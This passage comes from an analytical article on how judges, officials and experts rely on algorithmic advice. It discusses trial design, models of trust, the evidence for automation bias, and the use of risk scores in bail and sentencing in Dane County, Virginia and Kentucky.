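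In the capacity version, let *k* be the share of predictions that are high-risk. A judge who sees half the advice sees high-risk predictions in *k*/2 of her cases, so the effect is *g*(*J*₀ − *ck*/2). With full adoption, the effect is *g*(*J*₀ − *ck*), which is now the smaller of the two by *cgk*/2 (Proposition 5.4). Randomising by case therefore overestimates the effect of full adoption.

We can derive the low-trust result in the same way by replacing *k* with the system's error rate, *e*. The effect is *g*(*J*₀ − *ce*/2) when randomising by case and *g*(*J*₀ − *ce*) under full adoption, so randomising by case overestimates the effect of full adoption by *cge*/2. The appendix to Raji and Liu's paper gives the same expression, provided that the judge sees every outcome and her decisions don't change the outcomes.

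The table applies the three results with *g* at 0.2.

| Version | Assumed values | Effect when both judges see half the advice | Effect when one judge sees all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | *J*₀ = 0.4, *c* = 0.4 | 12 points | 16 points |
| Capacity constraint | *J*₀ = 0.8, *c* = 0.5, 40% high-risk | 14 points | 12 points |
| Low trust | *J*₀ = 0.8, *c* = 0.5, 46% wrong | 13.7 points | 11.4 points |

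(The propositions require *c* to be below 1 − *J*₀, which rules out the values in the last two rows. That limit keeps *J* from exceeding 1 in the exposure version. In the other two, *J* only falls, and the algebra works as long as it stays above zero.)

The low-trust result depends heavily on dividing errors by all cases. If the judge divided them by only the cases in which she saw advice, she would get an error rate of 46% in both trials, *J* would settle at 0.57 in both, and the difference between the measured effects would disappear in the long run. Dividing by all cases is reasonable if errors wear her down, because a day with fewer bad alerts is less tiring. It is less reasonable if *J* reflects her belief about the system's accuracy, since she learns nothing about accuracy from a case without advice.

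The measured effect can also be zero even when the judge relies on the system. If the system would detain ten defendants whom the judge would release, and release ten others whom she would detain, *g* is zero. A trial would then find no effect on the detention rate even if she followed every recommendation. So a trial that finds little change in average decisions, as the Dane County trial did, doesn't establish that the judge ignored the advice.

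### Designing around interference

Showing advice to some judges in every case and to others in none avoids mixing the two conditions. But real judges differ, so the trial needs many of them. With only one judge in each group, the effect of the advice can't be separated from the difference between the judges. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends randomising whole groups to deal with spillovers between conditions.

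*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a design that can also show how behaviour changes. Some people always get advice, some never do, some start at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. The *immediate effect* is the difference between first-time users and people who have never had advice, and the *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term users and first-time users. In the low-trust example, advice would raise detention by 16 points the first time a judge saw it and by 11.4 points once she was used to it, so the habituation effect would be −4.6 points. Following people after they lose the advice shows whether using it has made their unaided decisions better or worse.

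Wang and Baiocchi simulated a form of alert fatigue in which wrong advice makes people less likely to agree with the system. Their trial design needs many participants because only some of them contribute to each comparison. It estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising by case only when fatigue was at its strongest setting and the trial had more than about 5,800 decision-makers, but few court systems have that many judges.

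The bias it removes can also be small. Their formula implies that, with the same strong fatigue and a system that is right 75% of the time, a long trial that shows advice in half of the cases would overstate the improvement in accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. But 223 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed didn't deal with changes in behaviour, so they couldn't show how large the bias was.

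### The Dane County simulations

Raji and Liu also applied their model to the Dane County data. They divided the cases among two or three imaginary judges, used the equations to generate new decisions, and recorded how far the estimated effect moved from the original. They treated the real judge's decisions as the default decisions, even in cases where she had seen the assessment and might have decided differently without it.

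The simulations therefore show what the model implies for realistic cases. They can't test whether judges behave this way, because the model's equations generated the behaviour. Raji and Liu say they intend the simulations as an illustration, not as a basis for statistical conclusions.

In the exposure simulations, changing how the advice was distributed among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 cases involved non-white women, so estimates for them were already less stable. The effect on whether decisions were correct usually changed about a tenth as much as the effect on the decisions.

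For the capacity version, Raji and Liu varied the risk score at which the system recommends detention. They report in the main text that a lower cutoff reduced the measured effect, but in the appendix that it seemed to increase it. Either result is consistent with the model, because the effect depends on the product of *J* and *g*. A lower cutoff reduces *J* by producing more high-risk predictions, but increases *g* by making the system harsher compared with the judge.

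The low-trust simulations start with a system that is right about 54% of the time and raise its accuracy in steps. Raji and Liu say that a 10% boost raises accuracy to about 67%. That can't be right, because correcting 10% of all recommendations would raise it to at most 64%. According to the appendix, they corrected 10% of the *wrong* recommendations, which would raise it to only 58.6%. To reach 67%, they would have had to correct about 28% of the wrong ones. With *J*₀ at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5, *J* would be 0.59 at an accuracy of 58.6% and 0.64 at 67%. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion that *J* rises with accuracy, but it makes the size of each step in the simulations uncertain.

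### Questionable assumptions

The low-trust equation requires the judge to see every outcome. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this is impossible in bail cases, where no one learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, but they still run the low-trust simulations on bail data. They suggest that the requirement may be roughly met in medical diagnosis, where a patient's condition usually becomes clear whatever the doctor decides.

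In the earlier bail example, the system was wrong about nine of the defendants it recommended releasing and 24 of those it recommended detaining. If the judge had seen all 33 errors, her *J* would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.64, but she saw only the nine, so it would have fallen to about 0.76. A system that errs mostly by recommending detention would therefore lose less of her trust than one that makes the same number of errors by recommending release.

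The equation also gives old and new errors equal weight. If 20% of the first 1,000 predictions were wrong, one more error would lower *J* by only 0.0004. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, recent errors count for more. Suppose the judge's running error rate after each case is 0.9 times its previous value, plus 0.1 if the advice was wrong. If the running rate is 20%, another error raises it to 28% and lowers *J* from 0.70 to 0.66, however many cases she has seen.

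The difference between the two judges matters when a court improves its system. Suppose the error rate was 46% for 1,000 cases and then fell to 20%. After another 100 cases, the judge who weighs all errors equally would still have a *J* of about 0.58, while the judge who gives recent errors more weight would be back at about 0.70. The Dane County test was also more likely to detect interference with the second judge, because her decisions would depend on what happened the day before. Its null result is weak evidence against strong effects of this kind.

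A larger problem is that *J* is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. In the model, a judge's private information can affect her default decision, but it doesn't help her choose which contrary advice to follow. In practice, errors may make people more careful rather than uniformly less trusting. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more.

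If errors lower the housing official's chance of following contrary advice to 0.69, whether the advice is right or wrong, she gets about 77 of her 100 files right. Suppose she instead starts checking the advice and, in the disputed files, follows 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Her overall chance of following contrary advice is again 0.69, but she gets about 82 files right. A drop in reliance after errors could therefore make her decisions more or less accurate, depending on which advice she stopped following.

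### When people must check to see errors

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) drops the assumption that people see errors automatically. It simulates 400 workers who each face 100 tasks in sequence. For each task, they can work alone, accept an AI's answer without checking, or check it, which takes effort. Workers who check learn how good the answer was, while those who don't get a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. Workers then update their beliefs about the AI and choose again.

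This reverses part of the low-trust explanation, because trust affects how many errors people discover. Suppose a judge with *J*₀ at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5 sees advice in every case, and 46% of it is wrong. If she checked 29% of it and learned of no other errors, she would notice errors in about 13% of her cases and her *J* would be about 0.73. If she stopped checking, *J* would return to 0.80, even though the advice had not improved.

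Biswas also lets the simulated workers see how their colleagues use the AI. With hard tasks and a poor AI, about 29% of choices involved checking when colleagues' behaviour had no influence. That share fell when seeing others skip the check made skipping more attractive, reaching 0.2% at the strongest level of influence. Over-reliance, measured as all unchecked use of wrong or partly wrong answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. This measure includes cases where the worker would have been wrong alone. Sharing experiences of the AI's answers made workers' levels of trust more alike but left average over-reliance about the same.

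At a moderate level of social influence, simulated workers checked only 4% of the time. Making checking easier raised this to 12%, while letting workers see when colleagues checked raised it to 100%. But the comparison was uneven, because the simulation made seeing a colleague check more than three times as influential as seeing a colleague not check. When visible checking had less influence, the rate recovered only partly. Biswas chose the settings to explore possible mechanisms and did not fit them to data from a real workplace, so the percentages aren't forecasts. A trial that varied whether officials could see their colleagues' checks would test the idea directly.

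## Automation bias compared with justified reliance

Someone who stops checking a system's advice will eventually accept a wrong recommendation. Observers often call this *automation bias*, a tendency to favour automated advice and discount contrary evidence beyond what the advice deserves. It is hard to establish that someone gave the advice more weight than it deserved. An official may accept wrong advice because she trusts machines too much, or because she sensibly follows a good system that was wrong in this case, and her case records look the same in both situations.

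### Commission and omission

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. In an error of *commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a housing official refuses a household that qualifies because the system recommended refusal. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the city's software doesn't flag a tenant who is about to lose their home and nobody visits.

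The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without one noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

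Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false warning to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such a warning, not shut it down.

The student experiment is good evidence of bias because the correct information was in front of the participants. Reading the gauges took attention away from flying, but the students without a computer did both and missed almost nothing. The result covers only the events on which the computer failed, so it doesn't measure how much the computer helped or hurt over the whole flight.

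### Trust, complacency and anchoring

High trust in a system is not a bias if the system is reliable enough to warrant it. An official with calibrated trust would still show automation bias if she followed a recommendation despite good evidence against it, such as a landlord's assurance that a family can stay until spring.

*Complacency* is a failure of attention. A complacent operator monitors the system too little, usually because it has worked well so far, and misses faults she would have caught doing the job by hand. Complacency often leads to omission errors, so the two concepts overlap, and some researchers have proposed merging them, but they are not identical. A student who never looked at the gauges was complacent, but one who saw that they contradicted the computer and obeyed it anyway had paid attention and discounted what she saw.

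*Anchoring* is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards information they saw early on, often a number, whatever its source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can have this effect on estimates. In the earlier example, the housing official raised her estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing the system's 65%. If the 65% had come from a roulette wheel, the whole shift would be an error. Because it came from a system with a good record, some of the shift is justified, but the size of the shift alone can't show how much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on a system's output as one facet of automation bias. That is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but a person who would have moved just as far towards a colleague's number isn't showing any special deference to machines.

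### The missing premise

Accusations of automation bias often take this form:

1. The system's advice was wrong.
2. The person followed it.
3. Therefore, the person was biased.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that following the advice was not the best policy, given what the person knew or could reasonably have found out. A housing official who can't tell which of her answers are wrong does best to follow the system every time, because she then gets ten more files right than she would by using her own judgment. This policy still produces 14 commission errors, in which she accepts wrong advice although her own answer was right.

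Omission errors can be justified too. If missing a tenant who loses their home is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the official does best to visit only the tenants the software flags. For every 1,000 tenants, she then misses ten who will lose their homes, but finding them would take 770 more visits.

Several kinds of evidence could help to supply the missing premise, and none of them is conclusive alone.

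- People may abandon right answers for wrong advice. This shows that the advice changed the decision, but it has to be set against the wrong answers that people abandoned for right advice. The official who always follows the housing system loses 14 right answers and gains 24.
- People may ignore visible contrary evidence, as the students did with the gauges. This is the most direct evidence, provided that they could see the evidence, understand it and know that it was more reliable than the advice.
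- People may follow the same advice more often when a researcher labels it as a machine's. That isolates the effect of the source. It still isn't an error if, in their experience, machines are more accurate at the task.
- People with the system may do worse than people without it. The comparison has to include cases where the advice is right, because almost any useful adviser makes people worse off in the cases where it is wrong.

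A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that erroneous advice from clinical software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. A hospital would also need to know how often the software was wrong, and how much it helped when it was right, before concluding that its doctors followed the software too much.

The first step of the argument can also fail, because the reference labels may be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) studies people who label medical images with an AI's help. If the AI tends to miss a certain kind of abnormality and the reference labels miss it too, the scoring penalises participants who correctly disagree with the AI and rewards those who follow it. The paper therefore scores the same experiment twice, once against the original labels and once against the consensus of expert radiologists.

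### When checking stops being worth it

People can also reduce the number of errors by checking. Suppose the official can check any recommendation by phoning the landlord. A check costs 1 unit of her time and catches 60% of the system's errors, and it never leads her to reject right advice. An error that she doesn't catch costs 10. Checking pays when

(1 − *a*) × 0.6 × 10 > 1

which means when more than one in six recommendations is wrong, or when *a* is below about 83%. The table gives the costs for 100 applications.

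| System's accuracy | Policy | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Check everything | 100 | 8 | 80 | 180 |
| 80% | Check nothing | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | Check everything | 100 | 4 | 40 | 140 |
| 90% | Check nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

At 80% accuracy she should check, and 8 of the system's 20 errors reach applicants. If the city buys a system that is right 90% of the time, she should stop checking, and all 10 errors reach applicants. A researcher who measured only how often she followed wrong advice would see the rate rise from 40% to 100% and might diagnose severe automation bias, although she made the right choice both times.

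In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a well-known finding from a review by Lyell and Coiera that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues call it paradoxical that better automation should lead to more bias, and attribute it to human factors and training. But part of the finding may be explained by people checking less because checks are less useful when errors are rare. To show that people checked too little, a researcher would need to know how much effort the checks took and how much harm the errors caused.

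The calculation adds staff time and applicants' losses together, but in a housing office these fall on different people. When the office adopts the better system and stops checking its recommendations, it saves 100 units of staff time. Errors rise from 8 to 10, which increases applicants' losses from 80 to 100. The total falls by 80, and the office could use some of its savings to compensate applicants, for example by paying for a fast appeal. But the calculation doesn't require this, and without compensation, families the city wrongly refused don't benefit from the saved staff time.

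If the official counted only her own time, she would never check, even at 80% accuracy, and 20 errors would get through. If the city counted each error as a loss of 20 to the applicant instead of 10, checking would be worthwhile at 90% accuracy as well (a total of 180 with checking, compared with 200 without), and only 4 errors would get through. Her reliance on unchecked advice can therefore be justified from the office's point of view but not from the applicants', even if she is right about how accurate the system is.

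### Pathologists who changed right answers

Rosbach and colleagues tested for automation bias in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common method of DNA sequencing.

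In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, an expert moved from the right side of the cutoff to the wrong side in line with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The AI also corrected 29 wrong answers, so the switches it prompted across the cutoff did slightly more harm than good. The experts' estimates still became more accurate overall, with the average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

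In the 38 cases, experts abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice, which is the first kind of evidence in the list above, but the 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Experts could not make this error in those judgments, so the rate among the rest must be higher. But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Estimates of tumour cells by eye are known to be inconsistent, and an expert who says 27% one day may say 23% two weeks later without any advice. Both the 38 harmful changes and the 29 helpful ones therefore probably include some that would have happened anyway, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

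The same problem affects the measure of anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. But the AI's weight could be positive even if experts ignored the AI, because an expert's second look at the image and the AI's estimate would both tend towards the true percentage. Even if the 0.44 measured only influence, it wouldn't be obviously excessive, since Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is rational. Experts in the study also moved less towards the AI's poorer estimates, which suggests some discernment, although they didn't ignore those estimates altogether.

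Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts were less accurate on their own when they had to hurry, so some increase in reliance on the AI was justified. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues report that these switches were more severe under time pressure, with average errors of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. But with only 19 cases in each group and a spread of about 20 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

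### Cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. All were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

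In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public's 52% was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking another answer, but someone who is right about three-quarters of the time needs a good reason to switch. The cadets' caution and much of the public's switching could therefore be justified by the difference in their skill. However, the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on the five practice trials, so skill as measured there doesn't explain all of it. The groups also differed in nationality and in the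 share of women, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and it classes this as algorithm aversion. These rejection rates are implausible. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of all correct advice. Cadets with a 77% success rate in practice can't have disagreed with nearly that much of it. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer, heard the adviser agree, and kept it. If so, the comparison between bias and aversion is not very informative, but the figures for following wrong advice are unaffected because they count only people who changed their answer.

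The adviser labels provide a cleaner test of automation bias. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and 6.1% when it was labelled as a human analyst's. For the public, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these participants showed no clear preference for machines. But cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%, compared with 4.6%). Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

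### An experiment in which scepticism paid

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and included mistakes of the kinds that language models make. Each worker saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the workers also had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

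The small extra burden of entering corrections made workers reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors, much as the manager's 20-minute form discouraged overrides in the housing office. These workers were still slightly more accurate than those who didn't have to enter corrections (68% compared with 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct figures, though accuracy was about the same in a model that adjusted for other factors. The missed errors look like automation bias caused by laziness, but the requirement made workers more reluctant to override in general, and some of the overrides it prevented would have been mistakes.

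Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics, which Beck and colleagues describe as dangerous over-reliance. The result depends partly on the mix of suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected them all would score 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all.

In a made-up example, a sceptic who catches 80% of wrong figures and accepts 80% of right ones is 80% accurate whatever the share of wrong figures. A more trusting reviewer who catches 60% of wrong figures and accepts 95% of right ones would score 75% in Beck's mix, and so look over-reliant. With a system that is right 90% of the time, she would score 91.5% and the sceptic would still score 80%. Attitudes probably affect how people review advice, but an experiment in which the advice is often wrong can't show which attitude is better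 in an office where errors are rare.

Workers also seem to have missed many errors because they were hard to spot, rather than because they deferred to the suggestions. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were on the screen, so workers had evidence against these suggestions, but many may not have understood it well enough to use it. No group did the task without suggestions, so it isn't known how many workers would have made the same mistakes alone. Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found that this had no effect on how workers treated the rest.

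### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

An official who is unsure can sometimes ask for more documents instead of deciding. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to withhold an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used almost always got wrong.

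In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people without AI were right in 27.5% of cases, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it. In one of the experiments, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

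Some of the experiments paid participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. In one of these, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong and declined the other 41%, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and declined 8%. Access to AI increased the average loss to about 6 cents per question.

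Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results. This confuses the advice's actual accuracy with the accuracy participants had reason to expect. The researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI without telling participants. Some of the most advanced models of the time answered most of the same questions correctly quite often. A person who has found chatbots good at film trivia and is unsure about a question on a uniform may be reasonable to accept the AI's answer. If she is then 74% confident in it, she should also be willing to bet 10 cents on it, since the bet is worth taking at any confidence above 50%. She overestimates the AI's accuracy on these questions, so this is overtrust. Whether it is also automation bias depends on whether she ignored something that should have changed her mind.

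There is some evidence that participants did. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and the 10-cent stakes doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. The questions and the advice were the same, so some of the people without stakes could have done better. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether those with stakes thought harder or looked the answer up elsewhere. Either would be a form of checking, and it makes sense that people check a plausible answer more when they have money at stake.

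The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a human. They therefore show that people stopped saying "I don't know" when an answer was available, but not that a machine's answer has a stronger effect than a confident friend's. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is still untested whether people stop saying it to the same degree when the AI is usually right, as an office would hope.

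### Studies that found no automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks in their own field. Of the studies that found bias, five used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether someone would reoffend. Three others gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These counts are approximate, since the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. Accepting advice unchecked may be the best policy for someone paid by the task, so these participants' behaviour is weak evidence of how a judge or a nurse would act.

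*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three Dutch experiments. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from human experts, alongside warning signals from other sources. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts in the first experiment, with 605 people, the second, with 904 people, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

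Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and to resist it otherwise. They found it in the second experiment, where it was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. They didn't find it in the experiment with civil servants, which took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the general public.

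Measures of average reliance would not detect selective adherence. Suppose the housing system recommends refusing 50 applicants from one ethnic group and 50 from another, on equally good grounds. An official who follows 90% of the first set of recommendations and 50% of the second has followed 70% overall. That may be close to the level that the system's accuracy justifies, even though she has refused 45 applicants from the first group and only 25 from the second. The null result on labels also does not show that officials rely on advice to the right degree, because the label test would find no difference if people gave too much weight to algorithms and human experts alike.

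### Advice when no answer is correct

Most of these studies needed cases with a known correct answer, but some decisions don't have one. For example, two families may have equal claims to the last room. In a trial with many such pairs, researchers could make the system favour a randomly chosen family in each pair and record how often officials chose that family. Suppose they did so 86% of the time.

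Because the lean is random, officials who ignored the system would still match it about half the time, so a rate of 86% would be good evidence of influence. It would mean that the system settled about 72% of the choices and that the other 28% matched it half the time by chance. But neither the system nor the officials would have an accuracy, so there would be no way to compare *a* with *h* or to count the right answers people had abandoned. The 86% therefore could not be called over-reliance in the sense that applies to the other housing files.

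Whether it was a problem would depend on what the officials would have chosen otherwise. If they had no preference, they lost nothing by taking the system's suggestion and saved some thought. If they had a considered preference and dropped it, they gave up a decision that was theirs to make, for no gain in accuracy. If the system leaned at random, its suggestions would be fair to the families over many such cases, much like a coin toss. If it always leaned towards the family with the better-written letter, and officials still followed it 86% of the time, well-written letters would decide who got most of these rooms, and this would not show up in any measure of accuracy.

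## Judges and risk scores in bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or demand a deposit, called money bail. A defendant who can't pay usually stays in jail. In many places the judge also sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Courts record the scores and the decisions, so researchers can study how experienced judges use the scores in real cases.

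*Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges may still be using the scores, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

### Small average effects and the decisions behind them

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which considers a defendant's age and criminal record but not race or gender. It produces separate scores for the risk of missing court, committing any new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a promise to return that requires no deposit. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, so researchers know what it recommended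 even when the judge did not see it.

Imai and colleagues found that the judge granted 705 signature bonds both in the 943 cases without the printout and in the 948 cases with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later broke these decisions down by recommendation, and its counts give the following rates of cash bail.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
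|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge became more lenient where the PSA recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended cash bail, and the two changes cancelled out. The trial also gives an estimate of reliance. Without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. With it, the figure was 5.6 percentage points lower. If the advice never pushed the judge away from a decision they already agreed on, *r* was about 0.19. The sample is small enough that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.3. (The 70.1% agreement that Raji and Liu calculated for cases with the printout is an average over days. Over cases, it is 75.5%.)

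In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring the risk of people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those below a cutoff avoid jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used *regression discontinuity* to compare offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had nearly the same risk but received a different recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

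Judges still had plenty of discretion, and fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for offenders the policy covered with the change for those it didn't, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, but total incarceration and average sentence length for nonviolent offenders didn't change.

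### A new recommendation with the same prediction

In both places, judges got predictions and recommendations together, so the results can't show which mattered. Kentucky introduced them separately. The state has used risk assessments in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In early 2011, a court officer would add up a defendant's points on a checklist, phone the judge, and perhaps mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

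Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges required no money in about 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk cases.

Something other than the recommendation might explain part of that rise, so Albright also looked at defendants close to the 14-point cutoff. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the judge heard "moderate" for those below the cutoff and "high" for those above, and because more of the high-risk group had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16%.

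The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges were hearing the levels for the first time, the 6.2 points would include the effect of new information. Albright estimated how common this was from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. The range doesn't include sampling error, which is considerable for the period before the law because the data cover less than three months of it.

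Albright also looked at defendants facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without software that such a defendant is low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that these changes occurred because the law made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. In the abstract now on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes this more broadly as a change in the consequences of certain decisions. Trust in the checklist's accuracy is a poor explanation, because the predictions were the same before and after June 2011 and judges had no new evidence that they were right.

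The broader wording seems safer. A judge might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. The recommendation could also have changed the judge's beliefs about risk, because the three levels only rank defendants. A judge told that a defendant's risk is "moderate" doesn't know whether it is 10% or 40%, and might infer from the law that it is lower than she had thought. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors.

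### Recommendation-dependent preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how a recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes. Suppose that detaining someone who would have behaved well costs 1, and that releasing someone who then commits an offence costs 3. If the chance of an offence is *p*, the expected cost of release is 3*p* and the expected cost of detention is 1 − *p*. The judge should release the defendant when

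3*p* < 1 − *p*

which means when the risk is below 25%.

Now suppose the system recommends detention, and the judge expects an extra loss of 2 if she releases the defendant anyway and the release goes wrong. She might face an angry newspaper article or an audit. The expected cost of release, as she experiences it, is now 5*p*, so she releases only when

5*p* < 1 − *p*

or when the risk is below about 17%. She suffers no extra loss if the defendant behaves well, and the harm that an offence does to the public is still 3.

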